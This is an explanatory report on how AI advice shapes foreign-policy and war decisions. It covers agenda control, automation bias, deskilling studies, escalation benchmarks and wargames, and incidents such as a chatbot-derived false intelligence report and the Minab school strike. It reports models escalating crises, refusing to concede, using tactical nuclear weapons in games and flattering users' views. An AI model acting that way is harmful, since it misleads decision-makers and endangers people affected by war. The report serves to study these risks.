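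An official who checks answers may also reject right ones, as the radiologists in the knee study often did, and the calculations so far leave out this harm. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as missing a wrong one, and 1 per cent of answers are wrong, checking can help only if the official rejects fewer than about 0.6 per cent of right answers. If missing a wrong answer does twenty times as much harm, the limit rises to about 12 per cent. Telling officials to check everything important is therefore poor advice unless they can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

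### Before the minister reads anything

This kind of check can only catch errors in what the note includes. If the program has left out a report, verifying the note has almost no chance of revealing the omission, so the check has almost no value, however large the loss would be. The choice of facts could therefore settle the minister's decision even if every fact in the note is accurate. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes the same risk in research teams.

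Framing affects how people read the facts that remain. A 15 per cent chance that the airport will close is also an 85 per cent chance that it will stay open, and a note that gives only one of these figures contains no error to catch. Framing can also influence what people want. Research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep final approval. If a chatbot drafts the minister's statement of aims as "protecting staff" instead of "keeping the embassy open", the minister may come to judge every option by how well it protects staff.

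The shorter a list of options is, the more control its drafter has over the decision. Suppose the minister would rank four options from best to worst: drive the staff south, withdraw some of them, keep everyone in place, fly everyone out. If the drafter lists three of these, the minister will end up with their second choice at worst. If the drafter lists only two, the drafter can get the minister to choose anything except their last choice. In both cases, the minister chooses freely from the list. A longer list protects the minister only if the options really differ, and a chatbot can easily produce ten versions of the same withdrawal.

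### Once the recommendation has arrived

An official who agrees with a recommendation can usually pass it on, while one who disagrees has to explain why. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, describes the pressure on doctors in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert comments. A doctor who overrules the AI has to defend that decision if a mistake follows, so agreeing may seem less risky.

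Suppose a desk officer expects three times as much trouble for wrongly overruling a program as for wrongly following it. The officer should then overrule it only if they think it is more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. An officer who thinks the program is 60 per cent likely to be wrong will still forward its recommendation. The minister will think the officer agrees with it.

The recommendation has become the default, though nobody may have intended this. It could happen just because a form has a box for "reasons for departing from the system's rating" but none for reasons for accepting it.

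Lack of time makes any default stronger. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can begin investigating only after the proposal arrives, and every day of investigation delays the benefits. The less time there is before the opportunity passes, the more cursory the investigation and the more likely the superior is to rubber-stamp the proposal. Aghion and Tirole also note that company directors and thesis jury members are usually forced to approve if they wait for the documents before getting involved. A minister who first hears of the mutiny when the note arrives is in the same position.

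Software can leave people less time to review each item by producing more items. An officer who takes twenty minutes over each rating can check 24 in an eight-hour day. That is half of the output if the program produces 48 ratings a day and 5 per cent if it produces 480. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the gap between output and human checking will widen in many kinds of work, because more computing power increases what AI systems do but not how much people can oversee.

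An adversary's software can also shorten the time people take to decide. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that operators of some air defence systems may have only seconds to authorise an attack, which leaves no time to deliberate. Leaders deciding about war normally have longer, but if they believe the other side decides at machine speed, they may feel they cannot use the hours they have.

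### Losing the ability to disagree

An official can overrule a program only if they can still do some of its work. The best-known evidence that people lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

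Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using an AI tool with colonoscopies from AI-free days in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the first period and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 6.0-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

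Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients as possible explanations. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

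In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and may put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. In their view, the change is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating".

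A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the tool and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment, that final rate was not clearly different from their starting rate. These seven were also gaining general experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

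The two results can both be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using the tool. That would be of little help to a ministry, which would use its program every day and need its officers' unaided judgement on the day the program failed. Neither study measured what doctors do when the tool is running but gives a wrong answer.

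Skill also affects whether checking is worthwhile. If officers out of practice catch 40 per cent of errors instead of 60, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5 per cent, instead of 1.7, so they will check less and practise less. New recruits may have no skill to lose, because junior officers learn to judge briefings partly by writing poor ones themselves. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience as a staff officer at the White House, at the Pentagon and in US intelligence. Canter wants agencies to automate much of the work such officers do on papers and briefings, but warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking.

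### When everyone in the room agrees

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. AI advice could deepen it by looking like an outside opinion. Suppose a cabinet already expects a mutiny to collapse, and its officials have written their reports accordingly. A program given those reports will probably forecast a collapse, and ministers may take the forecast as independent support. A minister with doubts then has to argue against both their colleagues and the forecast. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user would make this worse, especially if the user already assumes the answer in the question.

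The effect can also spread across offices whose staff never meet. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) analyses a case in which some authors investigate a question carefully, others adopt the answer of a single AI, and a reader relies on a summary of the majority view. If the careful authors are right with probability q, the tipping point comes when a share 1 − 1/(2q) of the authors copy the AI.

The result was meant for scientific papers, but it applies equally to memos on whether a coup will succeed. If careful analysts are right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of a large number of memos is right even when the AI is wrong, as long as fewer than 37.5 per cent of the analysts rely on it. Above that share, the majority is right only when the AI is, so a summary of the memos is no more reliable than the AI. At 40 per cent, a wrong answer from the AI leaves only 48 per cent of the memos correct,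 even though more than half of the analysts still do careful work. Shi and colleagues found that models' errors tend to coincide, so checking the memos with a second AI may not help much.

The argument about groupthink is mostly theoretical, and the same software could also reduce groupthink. A minister can ask a chatbot for the strongest case against the cabinet's plan, so no official has to risk a promotion by writing it. This largely depends on whether someone in the group asks, which groupthink makes less likely.

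### Agency shared between person and system

In the models above, one party's authority comes at another's expense. Bode proposes instead that in military decisions, agency, the capacity to decide and act, is distributed between people and AI systems and arises from how they interact.

Bode places practices on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency. Too much data, too little time and automation bias push a practice towards the machine end. The same system can fall at different points on the spectrum depending on which unit uses it. A large operation contains many such practices, and one program's output can feed another. Bode insists that machine agency is never separate from people, because designers and the workers who label a system's data have built their choices into it. The military documents she examines tend to assume a neat hierarchy, with people in charge of tools.

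This describes the embassy decision well, but it does not provide a way to measure where a practice falls on the spectrum. A ministry might borrow a measure from Aghion and Tirole, who suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with an allowance for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A more direct test would be to give officials past cases with the program's recommendation altered and see how often their decisions change with it.

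Shifting a decision towards the machine can also improve it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots taking off from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the right angle and a pilot who tries to correct it is more likely to crash. The pilot remains responsible for the aircraft. However, the navy can test the computer over thousands of launches with the same goal, whereas a cabinet considering an evacuation or a war has far fewer comparable cases and often no agreed goal.

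### Haven't leaders always depended on their staff?

A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that it is nothing new. Aghion and Tirole's explanation of why superiors sign what their subordinates put in front of them does not depend on computers. According to Canter, staff officers at the Pentagon do essentially the same work as their predecessors did in 1956, and that work includes deciding what the leadership reads. Staff choose and frame the facts, draft three options of which two are unattractive, and deliver the folder an hour before the meeting. If the staff already held the real authority, the minister loses none when it passes to a program.

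The objection is right about the mechanism, and it shows that a minister without AI would not be deciding alone. But depending on a program differs from depending on staff in several ways, some of which favour the program.

Errors made by different people partly cancel out. If the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service each rely on their own analysts, a minister who hears all three accounts may notice that one is odd. If all three draft with the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Human staff can also share blind spots, particularly if they trained together, so the difference is one of degree.

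Sources are harder to trace when a minister relies on a chatbot. A desk officer can say that a report came from one nervous shopkeeper, and the minister can judge from the officer's manner how much weight to give it. A chatbot may write an equally smooth sentence whether the claim came from that shopkeeper, from ten diplomats or from no source at all.

A program has no career at stake, which is partly an advantage. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates recommend what suits them, such as a project that brings promotion or saves effort. They may also withhold information if they fear that a well-informed superior will overrule them. A minister can reject a program's advice without making its next answer worse. But a career also disciplines officials. An official who misleads a minister risks dismissal, and one who sees a disaster coming may ask to speak to the minister privately. The minister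 cannot threaten a program with anything, and it will not request a meeting to give a warning.

Finally, the model often belongs to a supplier rather than to the ministry. *Behavioural feasible set* observes that theories of delegation assume an organisation can set and revise its own boundaries through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. A ministry can retrain or replace its officers, but it may be unable to inspect or modify the model, a possibility that *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) allows for in its account of executives who use AI. If a supplier's update makes the model more cautious, the advice in every office that uses it may become more cautious at the same time, without any official having decided that it should.

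AI could also give a leader more control over the staff. In the 1997 model, an informed superior does not need the subordinate's recommendation. Suppose the minister from the earlier example uses a program to become informed about 60 per cent of decisions instead of 20. If the staff work as hard as before, they in effect settle 36 decisions in a hundred instead of 72. At two in the morning, a minister can ask a chatbot what the note leaves out, and may learn about the road south that no official thought to mention.

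Consulting an AI program instead of advisers makes a minister more independent only if the minister can judge its answers. Otherwise the minister depends on the program instead of the advisers. A leader may also use the program to bypass people who would object. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* warns that executives may selectively endorse evidence for the decision they already prefer, or suppress challenges to it. For example, a minister who wants to keep an embassy open can rephrase the question until a reply supports doing so, then show that reply to the doubters.

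The second opinion is also less useful if the staff wrote the note with the same model. If the minister asks that model what is missing from the options, it may well leave out the drive south again.

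## How does AI enter foreign policy decisions, and which way does its advice lean?

In the US State Department, the official who drafts a memo and the official who reads it can already consult the same chatbot, StateChat. The department introduced it in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98 per cent of US diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. Most public information about such systems concerns the United States, and even there, less is public the closer the work comes to a decision about war.

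### What officials use it for

The State Department has far more text than its staff can read. In 2023 it produced an average of 6,300 cables a day, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The fund, which pays for US government computer projects, is helping the department use AI to filter insights from its data. The department needs some kind of filter at that volume, but in the embassy example, the report about the airport's fuel disappeared at the filtering stage.

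StateChat also translates text and answers questions about the department's manual. Briefly's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* reports that the department wants it to carry out tasks too, such as filing leave requests. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) describes a plan to have the chatbot help choose the members of promotion panels, which would give it a small part in deciding which diplomats are promoted.

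In a 2025 survey, 90 per cent of regular StateChat users said it saved them time, on average 1.6 hours a week for each task, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. These are users' own estimates of speed and do not show whether the cables became more accurate. In The Foreign Service Journal's *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton warns that diplomats may believe their information is more extensive and accurate than it is, and that a chatbot may lose meaning when it translates and summarises.

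The US Defense Department, now also called the War Department, opened a similar service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, presents this as a way to get "a first, second and third opinion". But models tend to go wrong on the same questions, so three chatbots are probably less useful than three independent advisers.

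Some AI systems are meant for intelligence and planning. Erskine and Miller describe a 2024 partnership through which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the data company Palantir offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. They also describe Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that the company Scale AI promotes for planning operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". The consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested software to predict military aggression. These accounts mostly concern what companies offer or have tried. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, reports more directly on use, saying that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios".

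The model behind a government chatbot can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. In 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In the dispute that followed, the president told agencies to cancel their contracts with the company. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, StateChat switched from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the end date of its training data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Unless somebody supplied newer documents, StateChat's answers could no longer reflect the year in between.

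### From the battlefield to the war-room

Most debate about military AI and most attempts to regulate it concern weapons and the choice of targets. Erskine and Miller want equal attention for the earlier decision to start a war. Officials who defer to software when choosing targets could also defer to it when deciding whether to fight, and the harm could be greater. Erskine and Miller expect AI to spread to these decisions because it is already common in other fields, states want to match their rivals, and technology companies now sell models for defence. They accept that this is still speculation.

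AI could contribute to a war through automated self-defence, in which a system responds on its own to an apparent attack, or through decision support. To illustrate the first, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines a clash between uncrewed submarines that escalates partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot.

Governments have done more to rule out the first route than the second, at least in nuclear matters. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. A leader could keep that promise while relying entirely on an AI system's account of what the enemy is doing. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the risks states take with nuclear AI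 will depend on how sure they are that their weapons would survive a first strike. A state confident that it could retaliate has less reason to automate dangerously to save a few minutes.

Erskine and Miller's project groups the problems into four "complications":

1. AI displaces human judgement. Deterrence assumes that the people on the other side deliberate, feel fear and hold back. If software shapes or makes their choices, a state may misread them and escalate a crisis that nobody wanted to escalate.
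2. People defer to the software and lose skills. This covers the automation bias and deskilling found in cockpits and clinics, along with the question of when trust in a system is justified.
3. Nobody can fully explain the output. Other states and a country's own citizens expect reasons for a war. Inquiries into past wars have relied on records of meetings, and an opaque program may leave no comparable record of why it produced a warning.
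4. Organisations change around the software. Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that a state which relies on such systems may become worse at learning, and so less responsive to criticism from abroad.

The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect different ones to develop their own AI systems. A president could then receive several conflicting machine assessments in the middle of a crisis. That would be confusing, but it would at least reveal a disagreement that might stay hidden if the agencies shared a single model.

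### The first tests of models' advice

In early tests, researchers had language models act for states in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. All five escalated the conflict at first. Most also took violent or nuclear action in rare cases, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

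In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it included a human comparison, which the two large benchmarks that followed lack.

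The first of these, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI. It used 400 multiple-choice scenarios, a hundred each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into them produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and can either accept the existing border or send troops to occupy the disputed area. The questions have no agreed right answers, so the benchmark measures which way a model leans, not how good its advice is.

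The seven models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, were the most escalatory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were much less so. Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time, according to CSIS's May 2026 commentary *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. A larger version of Llama 3.1 recommended force much less often than the small one, so knowing which company made a model is not enough to predict its advice.

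The number of options also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to avoid it, but mostly recommended a threat when there was a third option. An official who offers a chatbot two choices may therefore get more warlike advice about the same crisis than a colleague who offers three.

Advice also varied with the country named. In the two-option scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 each recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when Jensen and colleagues compared only scenarios that all five countries shared. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the pattern to the models' training data, but the benchmark did not test that explanation.

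In the cooperation scenarios, however, every model recommended cooperating more than 75 per cent of the time for all five countries. The rate was somewhat higher for the United States and Britain than for the others, so the models were not simply hawkish towards the West.

### What tests from 2026 found

The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests newer models, though several of these have since been overtaken too. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concern a crisis or conflict. In those, the model must choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

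Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its crisis answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

The repeated questions revealed a problem that a single answer would have hidden:

| Model | Questions with the same answer all five times | Questions with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
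|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

On about a quarter of the questions, whether an official saw a nuclear option recommended could depend on which of five answers to the same prompt they read. Asking several times would reveal this inconsistency, but consistent models are not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

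The country named still made a difference, but in a new direction. On average, models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest figure of the nine nuclear-armed states. This does not prove that models now give the United States more restrained advice than before, because the 2025 benchmark covered conventional force. Some of the differences between countries may also reflect their actual nuclear policies. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned that promise.

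Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The added sentences increased the share of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly affect the other five models. An official who writes "existential threat" in a question may therefore get different advice from some models.

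A model's leaning in one area did not carry over to others. Gemini chose no escalation in 58 per cent of its crisis answers, more than any other model, but declined to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. All eight models almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them.

This last result conflicts with the CSIS commentary from May, which described an earlier stage of the study with seven models. The commentary reported that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to favour acquiring them. It presented this as a problem with Chinese models. In the August paper, nuclear use is below 2 per cent for every model, and no two models differ significantly on acquiring the weapons. The paper also does not attribute the differences between models to the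 developers' nationality, since ERNIE is Chinese and had the lowest rate of nuclear choices. A government choosing a model should rely on the later figures.

### When models play the enemy

Staff can also use a model to simulate an adversary. In 21 simulated crises, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and separately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

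In 95 per cent of the games, both sides at least issued nuclear alerts or made similar signals. No model used any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent and always used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

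GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's crisis questions but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game has many turns and a question has only one. Still, a ministry that tested the model with single questions would have learned little about how it behaves in a long contest with a winner and a loser. If planners then used it to play an adversary, they might mistake the model's failure to back down for a trait of the real adversary.

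Other tests also suggest that the set-up matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions framed the dispute in terms of coercion. Escalation included economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as well as military moves. Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk", but ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* reports that Claude often chose peace over victory in the board game Diplomacy.

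AI advice can be poor even when it does not favour war. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) scored six chatbots on three scenarios drawn from the institute's work in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The average score rose from 26.7 out of 100 in 2025 to 37.1 in 2026. ChatGPT scored highest, at 47, below the pass mark of 50. AI advice can also favour a particular government. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a think tank.

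The tests have changed too much since 2024 to show whether newer models favour force more or less than older ones did. Models still differ widely from one another, and their answers still depend on how the question is set up. Neither CSIS benchmark tested GPT-4.1, the model StateChat switched to.

### Why foreign policy is a hard case

A person improves on an AI system by learning when to overrule it, which usually takes many similar cases and prompt feedback on who was right. The trivia players in Gor and colleagues' tournament had these conditions. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why officials often lack both. Pozniak and Sania also screened nearly 80,000 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers that evaluate AI for foreign policy work.

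Comparable cases are scarce. Horowitz notes that an algorithm meant to detect a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data, because there is no large collection of real attacks. Records of smaller crises are also limited. Suppose the embassy's program gave a 15 per cent chance of airport closure in each of ten past crises, and the airport stayed open in all ten. That would happen about 20 per cent of the time if the forecasts were right, and about 68 per cent of the time if they overstated the danger fourfold. The record is some evidence that the program overstates the danger, but it is far from proof, and the decision to evacuate depends on whether it does.

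Feedback on diplomatic decisions is slow and often ambiguous, because their effects may take years to appear and may have several causes. If a state threatens force and its rival does not attack, nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the threat. Likewise, an official who overruled a program's advice to make the threat might never find out whether that was a mistake.

Adversaries also conceal their aims and plans, so the evidence that reaches both the official and the program may be deliberately false. Even accurate evidence about past behaviour can mislead if the adversary changes course. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike, which the game's random accident rule then turned into all-out nuclear war.

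The people in charge may not agree on what they want, and a more accurate program would not settle that disagreement. A government may pursue security, legitimacy, trade and its own survival in office at once. In the embassy case, a 15 per cent chance of closure justified leaving because the ministry judged having staff trapped to be twenty times as bad as a needless evacuation. If ministers thought it only five times as bad, leaving would make sense only above about 17 per cent, so the same forecast would justify staying.

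Finally, because some losses are permanent, a state cannot try out a war the way a company can release a flawed product to a few customers and then fix it. Pozniak and Sania therefore propose dividing foreign policy work into smaller tasks that researchers can test, and having people combine the results. For example, a ministry could check summaries of old cables this way.

### Can a forecast settle whether to fight?

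Under just war theory, a long tradition of thought about when war is justified, a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that this principle is less suited to forecasting software than it seems. Software can count tanks and money, but morale, will and luck also decide wars. Success can also be defined in different ways. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability.

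Renic's deeper worry is that leaders will rely on forecasts instead of deliberating about whether to go to war. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and underestimated the other side's will to continue. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good program would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country fell apart afterwards.

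The case for using AI in foreign policy begins with how badly people make decisions without it. Renic concedes that leaders have long overestimated their chances of victory, and that revenge and fear have driven them into reckless wars. Experts make large mistakes too, as when many in both Russia and the West expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022. Software does not hold grudges or get tired. Erskine and Miller summarise a more hopeful argument by Karina Vold, who suggests that AI could help commanders picture a situation and could limit and rank their options.

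Renic is right that no forecast can determine what would count as success. But a government that has chosen an aim still needs to know its chances of achieving it, and a program might estimate those better than the experts did in 2022. The Libya example is weaker evidence against forecasting, because a minister could also have asked about the years after the victory. It does support Renic's fear that a precise answer to the military question will discourage people from asking the political one, though that fear is based on history and argument, not on experiments with AI.

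Vold hopes that AI will limit the options, but a shorter list increases the danger of agenda control. Some evidence suggests that models can lengthen the list instead. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The gain in new ideas was modest, however. Across all the subjects, at least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of the models' 40 alternatives to the answer the model usually gave anyway.

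A minister could also use the benchmark's method to check for their own biases, by describing a dispute to a chatbot with the two countries' names swapped. A blockade that seemed restrained when their own navy imposed it may look like an act of war when the rival imposes it. If the chatbot's advice changes too, the minister still has to work out whether the cause is a real difference between the two states or a bias in the model.

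## What has happened when officials and forces relied on automated advice?

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst who wrote the report had relied on a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The public account relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode, because the Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's questions.

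### How a chatbot's answer became a boarding operation

Two summaries of CNN's story, Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), describe this sequence of events:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from sources such as intercepted messages, and misidentified the cargo.
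2. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report.
3. The report circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm.
4. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

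CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of classified intercepts may point to a government system, but a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the error. If a routine check caught it, the military has a working safeguard, though it acted late, but if one sceptical officer happened to ask a question, the next false report may get through.

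Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who passed on a wrong answer, although nobody has reported what checks the analyst made. It is less true of the report's readers, most of whom probably believed they were relying on a trained analyst, since officials apparently learned that a chatbot was involved only when they looked into the report. Knowing about automation bias would not have helped these readers, because the report looked like any other.

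The military's lack of a common rule therefore seems at least as important as the analyst's mistake. CNN reported that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

Intelligence officers made this kind of mistake before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and much harder to see the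 data behind it.

One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", but that is one person's guess about how China would have responded. The *Yinhe* affair ended in a diplomatic row, but China had agreed to that inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded the ship during another war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg's investigation found that the strike killed at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command,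 testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The role of outdated data is the best-supported part of the story. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US military databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, when it was in use as a school. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that an analyst warned the Pentagon of a problem with the data before the strike and that nobody acted on the warning.

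The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg that several failures contributed to the strike, including flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. This list comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline names only AI, although the list includes several causes.

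The AI is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide whether to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

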